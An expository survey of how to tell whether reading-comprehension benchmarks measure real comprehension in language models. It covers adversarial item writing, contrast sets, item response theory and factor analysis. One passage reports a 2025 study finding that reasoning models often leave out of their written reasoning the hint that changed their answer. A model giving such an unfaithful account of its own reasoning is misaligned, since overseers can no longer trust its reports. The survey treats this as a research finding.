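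Wang and Song's design avoids this difficulty by comparing two versions of the same text that differ only in the name. If a model answers differently when "Maria Keller" becomes the name of a famous actor, the rest of the text can't be the reason. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the model was trained on. Their results also suggest that altered facts are no longer enough to detect when current models answer from memory, at least in short and simple texts, so a test should include questions that the passage doesn't answer.

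Even when a passage is invented, a model may be familiar with the type of question. To address this, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If training raises the score on one reading test and leaves the other unchanged, the model has probably learned something about the first test, and there is little reason to think it reads better.

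## Building questions that require the intended reading process

Most of the experiments so far looked for faults in existing questions. A test maker can also try to write questions that a program will get right only if its answer depends on what the text describes, as Messick's substantive aspect of validity requires. Sugawara and colleagues call such questions shortcut-proof. No known method guarantees that a question is shortcut-proof, but several make shortcuts harder to use.

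### Filtering out the easy items

Adversarial filtering starts with a finished pool of items and deletes the ones that simple programs can solve. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a version called AFLite. It requires an adversary, a language model that researchers first fine-tune on a small part of the training data. The adversary turns each item into a list of numbers, and the procedure then repeats these steps:

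1. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a weak classifier on one part, using only the adversary's numbers, and let it predict the labels of the other part.
2. For each item, work out what share of these predictions were right.
3. Delete items whose share is above a chosen threshold, and stop once a round deletes very few.

Suppose 50 classifiers predict the label of a pair whose hypothesis is "Nobody is outside", and 48 correctly predict "contradiction". That share, 0.96, is above a threshold of 0.75, so the filter would remove the pair. Filtering doesn't require anyone to know why a pair is easy, so it can remove clues that no researcher has noticed.

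Phang and colleagues filtered the evaluation items of four datasets with 18 different adversaries. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering. On the items that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%.

The filtered tests were harder but not clearly better measures. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% against the strongest adversaries, so a few items could change their ranking. The ranking also depended on which adversary was used, and a model usually fell several places when the adversary was built on the same pretrained model. The items that survived filtering were also the ones on which crowd workers had disagreed most. Some of these may be truly difficult, but a filter that keeps whatever programs get wrong will also keep items with a wrong or debatable label.

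Filtering can also go out of date. HellaSwag used a variant of it, yet Balepur and colleagues later found that a language model could often pick the right ending from the options alone. And as Sugawara and colleagues point out, filtering doesn't separate bias from knowledge. It deletes an item that everyday knowledge makes easy just as readily as one in which the word "nobody" gives away the answer.

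### Writing questions to beat a model

People can also write items while seeing a model's answer to each attempt. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the inference dataset ANLI this way in *Adversarial NLI*. Each crowd worker received a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each successful attempt, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and used it in the next round.

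One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The passage contradicts this, but the model answered "entailment". The hypothesis reuses the passage's words, so a model that relies on the kind of word matching HANS exposed would get it wrong.

Workers found it harder to fool the later models. Verified errors fell from 18.3% of all attempts in the first round to 8.1% in the second. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI got 90.8% of MNLI right, but only 25.4% and 22.1% of the test items from the second and third rounds, where guessing would get 33%. These scores are low partly because workers wrote the items in those rounds to fool RoBERTa models. Training on ANLI raised the scores to 48.9% and 44.4%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that, for most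 of the large language models they tested, removing nouns lowered scores far more on ANLI than on MNLI.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, applied the method to SQuAD's format. They kept a question only if the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the worker's was 40% or less. They ran the experiment with three models, the weakest being BiDAF, a network older than BERT.

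| Model in the loop | Attempts that beat it | Questions people could answer | Human F1 on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

The researchers then sorted 100 questions from each dataset by what answering them required. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. The new questions relied more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and combining facts. This is good evidence that a model in the loop can lead writers to ask questions that require more reading.

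However, the questions were hard partly because workers wrote them to beat one particular copy of BERT. By design, that copy got no exact matches on the questions that beat it. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with different random settings, it matched 19.7% of the answers exactly.

### Does beating a model skew the test?

Bowman and Dahl set four criteria for a benchmark. A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The labels should be reliable, there should be enough items to detect differences that matter, and the benchmark should discourage harmful social biases. The size criterion helps explain why hard items are attractive. A few thousand items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, although both rises remove 5% of the errors.

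They nevertheless object to building benchmarks from the items that a current model gets wrong. Suppose the current model answers 900 of 1,000 candidate items correctly, and the test maker keeps the 100 it missed. A new model also answers 900 correctly but misses only 10 of those 100. On the finished test, the new model scores 90% and the current model 0%, although they are equally accurate on the original 1,000 items. Researchers could therefore top the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes, even if it is no more accurate overall.

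Bowman and Dahl also expect such tests to lose the kinds of questions the adversary already answers well. If it handles negation, few questions with negation will survive, and a later model that is bad at negation will lose few points for it. The questions that Bartolo and colleagues sorted fit this prediction. Comparisons made up 11 of the 100 questions written against BiDAF, but only 1 of those written against BERT and 3 of those written against RoBERTa, which were both better at comparisons. The samples are small, but a test maker who chose a stronger adversary would have lost most of the comparison questions.

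In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions meant to fool a model or to write questions without a model, then fine-tuned models on each kind. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse across twelve other reading datasets. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain this. The experiment concerns training data, but it suggests that adversarial questions test somewhat different skills from ordinary ones.

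Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give the best-known defence in *Dynabench*, which introduced a platform for collecting such data. They argue that the worst case matters more than the average case for systems that people will rely on in critical settings. They propose putting several models with different designs in the loop to avoid favouring one model's weaknesses. They would test every system on all earlier rounds and on good fixed test sets to keep checking older skills, as programmers keep old software tests. They would also mix in ordinary items, preferably naturally occurring ones. They concede that nobody can allow for the weaknesses of models that don't exist yet.

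Variety among the adversaries seems to matter. ANLI's later rounds used a group of models, but all were versions of RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance. Checking coverage by hand may also help. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels ANLI's development items by the type of inference they require, so a tester can see which types are rare. But using more adversaries would not remove the debatable items, because Phang and colleagues found such items whichever model did the filtering.

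These replies answer much of the objection, but they do so by making adversarial items one part of a broader test. Bowman and Dahl could accept that, since they consider adversarial writing a promising way to find faults in models and suggest holding occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary benchmarks. To improve the benchmarks themselves, they would rather have experts guide crowd workers, for example by paying a bonus for avoiding overused words, or edit the items afterwards.

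### Small edits that change the answer

Contrast sets are one way to do this editing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, advise dataset makers to slightly change items from their test set, usually so that the right answer changes. Most of an item's accidental clues remain, but they now point to the wrong answer. Jia and Liang's added sentences, by contrast, left the right answer unchanged and were meant to change the program's answer.

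One example is the story of the princess: "The princess climbed out of the tower while her mother was sleeping. She wandered a long way. Finally she went into the forest." The question is "Where did the princess go after escaping?" The table compares a reader's answers with those of two shortcuts. One shortcut gives the last place named in the passage. The other ignores the passage and always answers "forest", because escape stories often end there.

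| Edit | Right answer | Last place named | Always "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | forest | forest | forest |
| She "went into the village" | village | village | forest |
| She "went into the village, because she was afraid of the forest" | village | forest | forest |
| The question asks where she was before escaping | tower | forest | forest |

Both shortcuts look like comprehension on the original item, but they get only 50% and 25% of the whole set right. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a program gets every item right. Neither shortcut does so on this set.

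The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one strong fine-tuned model on each. Four of the datasets test reading (BoolQ, DROP, Quoref and ROPES). DROP questions require counting and arithmetic, Quoref questions require working out who or what an expression refers to, and ROPES questions require applying a described effect to a new situation.

| | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
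|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES (exact match) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |

The DROP edits show how the method can target a known artefact. Crowd workers had tended to ask about events in the order the passage described them. The model's F1 was 47.3 when the researchers changed the order or the dates, compared with 67.5 when they added more reasoning steps instead.

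The edited items were not much harder for people. On Quoref, human F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4, and on the other three datasets with human scores, the drop was at most three points. The researchers took the tests themselves, but none of them answered items they had written.

Consistency is easy to misread because it depends on accuracy. Suppose each set has two items and a program gets 80% of all items right. If its errors always come in pairs, it fails one set in five, and its consistency is 80%. If no two errors fall in the same set, it fails two sets in five, and its consistency is 60%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore measures consistency relative to the scores possible at a given accuracy. In ROPES, each set has one original and one edited item. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, consistency would be about 0.477 × 0.325, or 15.5%. The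 measured 17.6% is barely higher. Assuming the chosen originals were about as hard as the rest of the test, a right answer to the original was almost no evidence that the model could handle the edited version.

Gardner and colleagues stress that although contrast sets can expose a bad rule, passing one doesn't confirm that a program's rule is good. A program could pass the princess set by answering with the place named after "went into", or with the first place in the passage if the question contains "before". Another edit would expose this rule, but no set can catch them all. The edits are also limited to what the experts think of, and Bowman and Dahl warn that experts tend to write about the phenomena their field already studies.

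### Removing what a question should require

A question may not need the skill its writer had in mind. Sugawara and colleagues propose checking this by removing the feature that a question should depend on and giving the altered item to people. If they can still answer it, the question does not test that feature.

Suppose someone wants the princess question to test whether a reader can work out who "she" is. If they replace the pronoun with X, so that the passage ends "Finally X went into the forest", readers will still answer "forest", because nobody else in the story goes anywhere. The question depends on the pronoun only if the writer adds another traveller, as in "Her brother followed her. Finally he went into the village and she went into the forest." If X replaces both "he" and "she" in that version, readers can no longer tell who went where.

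This test requires few resources and can be run on a question before any program has seen it. The result is less informative when people fail, because the damaged text may simply have confused them. The test also doesn't rule out shortcuts that only programs use, such as those that seem to have helped BERT with completely shuffled RACE passages, so it makes sense to give the damaged items to both people and programs.

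### Linked questions and unfamiliar worlds

A single right answer is weak evidence of how a reader reached it, so a test can also include questions about the steps. For example, a reader should be able to say who escaped and from where before saying where the princess went after escaping. Sugawara and colleagues describe a dataset with questions about each stage of a scientific process, so that only a reader who has followed the whole process can answer them all. In CoQA, a dataset of conversations about passages, later questions often contain pronouns that refer back to earlier ones.

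Ho and colleagues review experiments that split multi-hop questions into sub-questions. Models often answered the full question correctly but got a sub-question wrong, which is hard to explain if they had combined the sub-answers to reach the full answer. In another experiment, a model still couldn't subtract one date from another after fine-tuning on such sub-questions, although it could subtract two numbers.

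A program may also get a sub-question wrong because the wording is unfamiliar, so sub-questions need the same control checks as any other difficult item. When questions are linked, one early mistake can lead to several wrong answers, so ten linked questions may provide less information about a program than ten separate ones.

Fictional passages guard against recall, but a passage can also contradict everyday knowledge. For example, a passage might say that bakers in a certain town pay people to take bread away, and that Ana takes two loaves home. Asked whether Ana now has more money or less, a reader who ignores the first statement will say "less", though the correct answer is "more". Sugawara and colleagues advise that a test of whether readers can give up a usual assumption should exclude every question that the assumption answers correctly.

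Such a question may partly measure how well a reader handles an absurd premise. Pairing it with an ordinary version, in which the bakers charge for bread, helps to separate that skill from reading. A program that answers "more" to one and "less" to the other has responded to the sentence that determines the answer. If it fails only the strange version, it may have relied on everyday knowledge, or the strangeness itself may have caused the error. Human scores on both versions would help to decide which explanation is right.

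### Asking for an explanation

Sugawara and colleagues also suggest making explanation part of the task. A program can cite supporting facts (the sentences that justify its answer), as HotpotQA requires, or give a derivation (the steps from the text to the answer, including any knowledge the text leaves out).

For the question of what would have happened if the princess's mother had been awake, the supporting fact is the sentence about the mother sleeping, which a program could find by matching the word "mother". The derivation is that a mother who is awake would probably notice someone climbing out of the tower and would want to stop her daughter, so the princess would soon be caught. None of these steps is in the passage, so a derivation is better evidence of understanding. However, it costs more to collect and is harder to mark, because people can divide the same reasoning into steps in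 many ways.

According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-3 and a fine-tuned T5 model lacked the skill to generate such structured explanations. Current models routinely write out long chains of reasoning. Substantive validity requires these chains to be faithful, meaning that they describe how the model actually reached the answer. A chain can be plausible, meaning that it would justify the answer, without being faithful.

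In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain option, and examined the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These percentages don't carry over to reading tests today, because newer models have replaced both and the questions tested knowledge rather than reading. But the results do show that a model can write a reasoned argument for an answer and leave out what led it there.

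Other evidence from 2025 is more favourable. In the experiments where reasoning models chose multiple-choice answers without seeing the question, their written reasoning passed the researchers' tests of faithfulness. It showed that the models tried to infer the missing question, which accuracy alone could not have revealed. Faithfulness probably varies with the task and with what influences the answer, so a tester can't assume it on a new test.

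A tester can still use an explanation by treating it as a prediction. If a program explains that the princess would be caught because her mother would see her, it should change its answer when the passage adds that the mother is blind and hard of hearing. If the answer stays the same, the explanation probably did not describe how the program produced that answer.

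## What patterns in scores reveal about the abilities behind them

Testers can find flaws in even carefully written questions, and learn something about what a test measures, by studying which programs got which questions right. If strong programs miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. If programs that do well on one reading test also do well on another, both tests may depend on the same ability. Psychologists use item response theory to study single questions and factor analysis to study how whole tests relate to each other.

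### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every item the same weight, although some items reveal more than others. Item response theory instead models the chance P that a particular test-taker answers a particular item correctly. In the two-parameter version,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

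Suppose an item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 0.5. A test-taker with ability 1 gets it right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.75)), or about 0.68, and one with ability 0 gets it right with probability about 0.32. If a were only 0.3, the probabilities would be about 0.54 and 0.46, so the item would barely distinguish between the two.

On a multiple-choice test, even someone with very little ability is sometimes right by luck. The three-parameter version therefore adds a guessing parameter c, which sets a floor under the curve:

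P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally tempting options, c is 0.25. It is lower if one wrong option attracts most weak test-takers, and higher if they can rule out some of the wrong ones. The table shows how four items of the same difficulty (b = 0.5) would behave.

| Ability | a = 1.5 | a = 0.3 | a = 1.5, c = 0.25 | a = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
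| 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Software estimates the abilities and the item parameters from the same table of answers, choosing values that make the observed answers probable. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Testers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the test-takers in the data.

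Two programs with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates. In the two-parameter model, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination (*a*), so a right answer on an item where *a* is 1.5 counts five times as much as one where *a* is 0.3.

The model also assumes local independence, meaning that among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item does not predict success on another. Reading tests can easily violate this, because a program that misunderstands a passage may miss all five questions about it. The model would then count one misunderstanding as five separate pieces of evidence. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found dependence between items in results for more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, and argue that, under current scoring, it undermines the use of these benchmarks as measuring instruments.

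### Placing a program on a human scale

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied item response theory to language tests in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They took 180 sentence pairs from SNLI and had nearly 1,000 crowd workers label each one. All five of the original annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half.

In the workers' answers, skill at recognising contradictions, entailments and neutral pairs came out as three separate abilities rather than one, so the researchers built a scale for each. They dropped items that didn't fit, which left 124. In one discarded pair, the premise described a man on stilts in a colourful costume and the hypothesis was "A man is performing on stilts". Better workers were not consistently more likely to label it "entailment", the answer in the key.

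The researchers then used these scales to measure a neural network trained on SNLI. The accuracies below come from a larger set of SNLI pairs of the same kinds.

| Pairs | Network's accuracy | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, all five agreed | 96.5% | 45 |
| Contradiction, all five agreed | 87.9% | 94 |
| Neutral, all five agreed | 88.0% | 66 |
| Contradiction, four agreed | 78.9% | 96 |
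| Neutral, four agreed | 83.0% | 67 |

The network had its highest accuracy but its lowest percentile on the entailment pairs, because nearly everyone found them easy. On the contradiction and neutral pairs, its accuracy fell from the easier set to the harder one, but its percentiles hardly changed, as should happen with a good scale.

All the entailment items had difficulties below −1.8, so they do little to distinguish average workers from excellent ones, and one more mistake could have lowered the network's percentile considerably. The network's high percentiles for contradiction may partly reflect artefacts in SNLI that it could learn in training but the workers could not.

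### Items that stronger programs get wrong

The last column of the table of example items shows an item with negative discrimination, where the chance of success falls as ability rises. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) looked for such items in SQuAD 2, using the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 questions. Three researchers inspected 60 questions by hand, ten from each of six groups. Questions with negative discrimination had a much higher rate of errors than questions with high discrimination. The answer key marked one question with negative discrimination as unanswerable, although the passage contained the answer. The researchers agreed only modestly in their judgments, so the exact error rate is uncertain.

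They also ranked the systems by ability and by accuracy on two separate samples of questions. The two ability rankings matched each other better than the two accuracy rankings did, especially when the samples were small.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a similar idea to 114 models from 2023 to 2026. Their 20,986 items cover factual questions, mathematics and choosing the better of several answers, but not reading. They fitted each item's curve twice, once assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would. If the second curve fitted better, they flagged the item. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. In one, the answer marked as better said that in Japan "women are expected to take the lead in business meetings".

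The language model GPT-5.4 classified answer keys as right or wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models, so the 95% partly measures agreement among strong models, which the method is also designed to detect.

Automatically deleting items with negative discrimination, which weak programs answer correctly more often than strong ones, could seriously damage a reading test. Suppose that all the strong programs have learned to match words, as BERT did on MNLI, while the weak ones guess. The strong programs will miss the items that expose word matching, and the weak ones will get some of them right. These items will have negative discrimination even though their keys are correct, and deleting them would remove the best part of the test. Someone therefore has to read each flagged item before removing it.

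### Which tests still separate strong models

An item measures ability most precisely for test-takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. In the two-parameter model, its information is a²P(1 − P). For the item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, this is 0.56 at ability 0.5 but only 0.05 at ability 3, where nearly everyone answers correctly. On a saturated test, most items provide similarly little information about the best models.

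*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) judged which of 29 datasets were still useful by measuring the slope of each item's curve at the ability level of the best model. The data came from 18 models, each tested at five stages of fine-tuning. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO, a test about the timing and duration of events, had the most items that could separate strong models. SNLI and MNLI had few. The models are now old, so the ranking of datasets is out of date, but some of the details show how to read such statistics.

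The guessing parameter exceeded 0.5 for about 56% of BoolQ items, which isn't surprising for yes/no questions. More troubling, the 20 most difficult items all had the answer "false", while 19 of the 20 easiest had "true", the more common answer. At these extremes, "difficulty" seems to have depended heavily on whether the correct answer was the one the models favoured, and a human reader might have found both groups equally hard.

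High discrimination can mislead too. HellaSwag was among the best tests for separating strong models, yet language models could later choose many of its answers from the options alone. Tests with span answers, such as SQuAD 2, had the highest discrimination. Vania and colleagues suggest that this may be because these tests allow so many possible answers, and they warn that the result doesn't make span selection the best test of understanding. They did not examine whether the datasets test their intended skills.

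### What it would take for reading to appear as an ability of its own

Item response theory can give every reading test its own ability scale, but it doesn't show whether the scales measure the same thing. Factor analysis addresses this by explaining the correlations between tests with a smaller number of unobserved factors. In the simplest case, each standardised score is

score = loading × factor + error

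where the loading says how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the error covers everything peculiar to the test. If one factor explains everything that two tests share, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose two reading tests each have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor that also affects mathematics and coding tests. The general factor then predicts a correlation of 0.64 between them. If they correlate at 0.64, there is no sign of a separate reading ability. If they correlate at 0.80, something else must account for the remaining 0.16, such as a second factor with a loading of 0.4 on each test (0.4 × 0.4).

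That second factor might not be reading. If both tests took their passages from Wikipedia and asked for spans, it could be familiarity with Wikipedia or skill at choosing spans. To support the claim that it is reading, a researcher would need several reading tests with different formats and sources, along with tests of knowledge and reasoning that use the same formats. The reading tests should then share a factor that the other tests lack, which is the convergent and discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. The models' reading ability would also have to vary in ways that their general ability doesn't predict. If every model that reads better is also better at everything else to the same degree, factor analysis can't separate reading from general ability, even if different mechanisms produce them.

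Researchers can estimate all the loadings from the data (exploratory analysis) or specify in advance which tests belong to which factor and check whether the data fit that structure (confirmatory analysis). In exploratory analysis, they must also decide how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

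### A "comprehension" factor, and a general one

Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an early exploratory analysis of 29 language models, published by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023. Burnell's team found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for 33% of what the tests had in common, the largest share of the three.

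The factor covered a mixed group of tests, which weakens the result as evidence of machine comprehension. The group included questions on Wikipedia articles and news summaries, but also WikiFact, which tests recall of facts, and a test of elementary science. The factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the models' size. The analysis included only 29 models, and its fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

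A 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac is closer to what Freiesleben recommends. They tested whether scores from 591 models reflected abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The scores instead fit a structure with a general factor behind every test, plus one factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The study therefore didn't find a reading ability separate from knowledge, though its tests had not been chosen to distinguish the two.

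### Separating ability from size

Kearns suspected that the general factor in such studies was mostly a stand-in for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variance.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets the logarithm of a language model's size influence its abilities, which in turn influence its scores. It also transforms each accuracy p on a task with chance level c into ln((p − c)/(1 − p)), because scores flatten out as they approach 100%. On a task with two options, a rise from 75% to 80% then counts as 0.41, while a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.81.

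In the structured model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The tasks most closely tied to the first factor involve counting and simple rules. The second is tied to sarcasm and everyday causal judgements, and the third to following a situation through many steps. Larger language models scored higher on all three factors.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but his comparison doesn't fully support this. When he transformed the scores but left size out, he got almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved the indices that weigh fit against complexity, but made the fit itself slightly worse.

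He also used the factors to predict scores on a task he had left out of the analysis. The structured model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error of 3.56. Size therefore matters a great deal, but models of the same size still differ in ways that carry over between tasks.

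### Abilities within a benchmark

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) combines the two methods by estimating several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on each ability. Ai2 analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but the analysis didn't use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which matched reasoning and safety, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated it.

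One useful exception is BBQ, a test of social bias in which a model reads about, for example, a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and then answers a question about them. Its scores were much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. A model may therefore do badly on BBQ because it confused who did what, rather than because it relies on a stereotype about old people. Conversely, a model could answer a reading question correctly without understanding the passage if a stereotype happened to match the right answer.

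The two dimensions also reflect which benchmarks Ai2 included. The data came only from reasoning and safety benchmarks, so a reading dimension was unlikely to appear, and its absence is not evidence that models lack a distinct reading ability.

### When two tests of validity disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of economically valuable work measure anything beyond general ability. Zhu fixed the hypotheses before analysing a leaderboard from July 2026. The main sample contained twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic, such as GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead of size.

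In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after Zhu removed the variation that release date could predict. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for predictions from the average of the other scores. The difference in error was small but clearly above zero (0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055).

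Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests' different standards. In a sample of 96, a second factor needed an eigenvalue (a measure of the variance it accounts for) of about 1.57 to stand out from random data, but its eigenvalue was only 0.91. Much less structure was enough to improve a prediction. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the improvement was not specific to economic benchmarks. The improvement did depend on the statistical method, and the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees.

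None of the twelve is an ordinary reading test, but the same lesson applies to reading tests. Reading may be partly distinct from other abilities even if reading tests form no factor of their own in a small sample. Finding that several factors predict a reading score better than one also doesn't prove that any of them is reading.

### Are models a population?

Factor analysis describes how the members of a population differ, and researchers who study people try to sample a population they can define. The available language models are a poor substitute for such a sample, because companies release the ones that do well in internal tests and many of the rest are modified copies of each other. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right answers were too similar. Vania and colleagues had 90 sets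 of answers, but these contained much less information than 90 independent sets would, because they came from 18 models, 12 of which were small versions of RoBERTa.

Zhu checked whether this mattered by keeping only one configuration of each model. The predictive result hardly changed (0.038), but the general factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. The apparent importance of general ability can therefore change a lot with the sample, even when some other conclusions hold.

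A general factor can also arise because models improve at everything over time. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds they hardly correlate. Scores from models released over several years may correlate for a similar reason. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its influence lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so much uncertainty that the true change might be zero.

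This objection has two weaknesses. Older children have larger vocabularies, and a vocabulary test that shows this is working properly. Likewise, newer and larger models may really read better, in which case removing the effect of date or size also removes real differences in ability. Size also doesn't fully explain the correlation between tasks. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

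The hardest objection to answer is that factors show only that scores move together. Researchers choose names such as "comprehension" after looking at the tests involved. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, reports that its analysis showed one dimension was not enough to explain the scores but could not identify the others. If a set of reading tests all rewarded word matching, adding more such tests would only make their shared factor clearer.

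Factor analysis needs experiments to establish what its factors mean. To check whether a supposed reading factor reflects reading, a researcher could include altered versions of the reading tests, such as questions without their passages and the edited items of contrast sets. If the factor predicted success on the questions without passages as well as it did on the full items, it would be hard to call it a reading factor.

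### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Comparing two groups on one test requires measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they are in. Suppose a reading test has a passage about cricket. English pupils will probably do better on it than American pupils who read equally well, so the questions on that passage are not invariant between the two groups. If the whole test were about cricket, we could learn little about reading from the difference in average scores.

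HANS suggests that invariance can fail badly between people and machines. Crowd workers did about equally well whether word matching gave the right answer or the wrong one, while BERT was nearly always right in the first case and usually wrong in the second. No single position on the human scale could produce both of BERT's results. If a test consisted mainly of pairs on which word matching works, as MNLI seems to, BERT could equal people's total score without the ability that produced theirs.

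The percentiles that Lalor and colleagues gave their neural network depend on the same assumption, because they estimated each item's difficulty from people's answers and then applied those estimates to the network. Vania and colleagues cite a 2019 follow-up study in which people's and models' responses correlated positively. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish invariance, since the responses could correlate even if a few items with telltale words were far easier for models than for people.

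To test invariance, researchers estimate each item's parameters separately in the two groups and look for items whose parameters differ, using other items they trust as a common reference. This takes many test-takers in each group. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* used 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and leaves open whether such small groups of related models are enough.

Kearns argues that researchers shouldn't expect theories of human ability to fit language models, and should instead build an account of models' abilities from the models' own results. On that approach, a reading test that fails invariance could still be a good measure of some ability in models. But its scores would not support the claim that a model reads at the level of an average adult, and "reading comprehension" might be the wrong name for the ability.

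### The background that people bring to a test

Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, argues that the problem starts before anyone looks at a score. In his example, Steff takes a reading test to get into university. On the way out, Steff says "next time" to a friend, who immediately replies "drinks?" Nobody needs a test to find out whether Steff understands language. The reading test presupposes this understanding and measures something more specialised, such as how well Steff handles written texts in a second language.

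Programs don't have this background of everyday language use, so a good score can't mean for them what it means for Steff. Schlangen also doubts that adding more tests solves the problem. Good results on many tests may count as convergent evidence, but that helps little if nobody has specified what the tests should measure. A fixed set of separate questions also leaves out how people in conversation refer to things around them, ask what the other person meant, and learn words as they go.

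He therefore wants to supplement written tests with dialogue games, constructed activities in which players use language to reach a goal. A household robot that can't find the box cutter, for instance, would have to ask which drawer its owner meant. A game would isolate such exchanges in a simpler setting, and its designer could control how much world knowledge the players need.

The strongest reply is that a tester can replace the missing background with evidence. We trust Steff's general command of language because we have seen people like Steff use it. We can also watch programs hold conversations and carry out requests, and check whether their scores on written tests predict how well they do these things. Zhu's data offer some support for this, since the economic benchmarks, which involve professional work and tasks with several steps, correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly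 as with each other. A defender can add that many people who use reading benchmarks only want to know how well a program handles written documents, which doesn't require it to hold a conversation.
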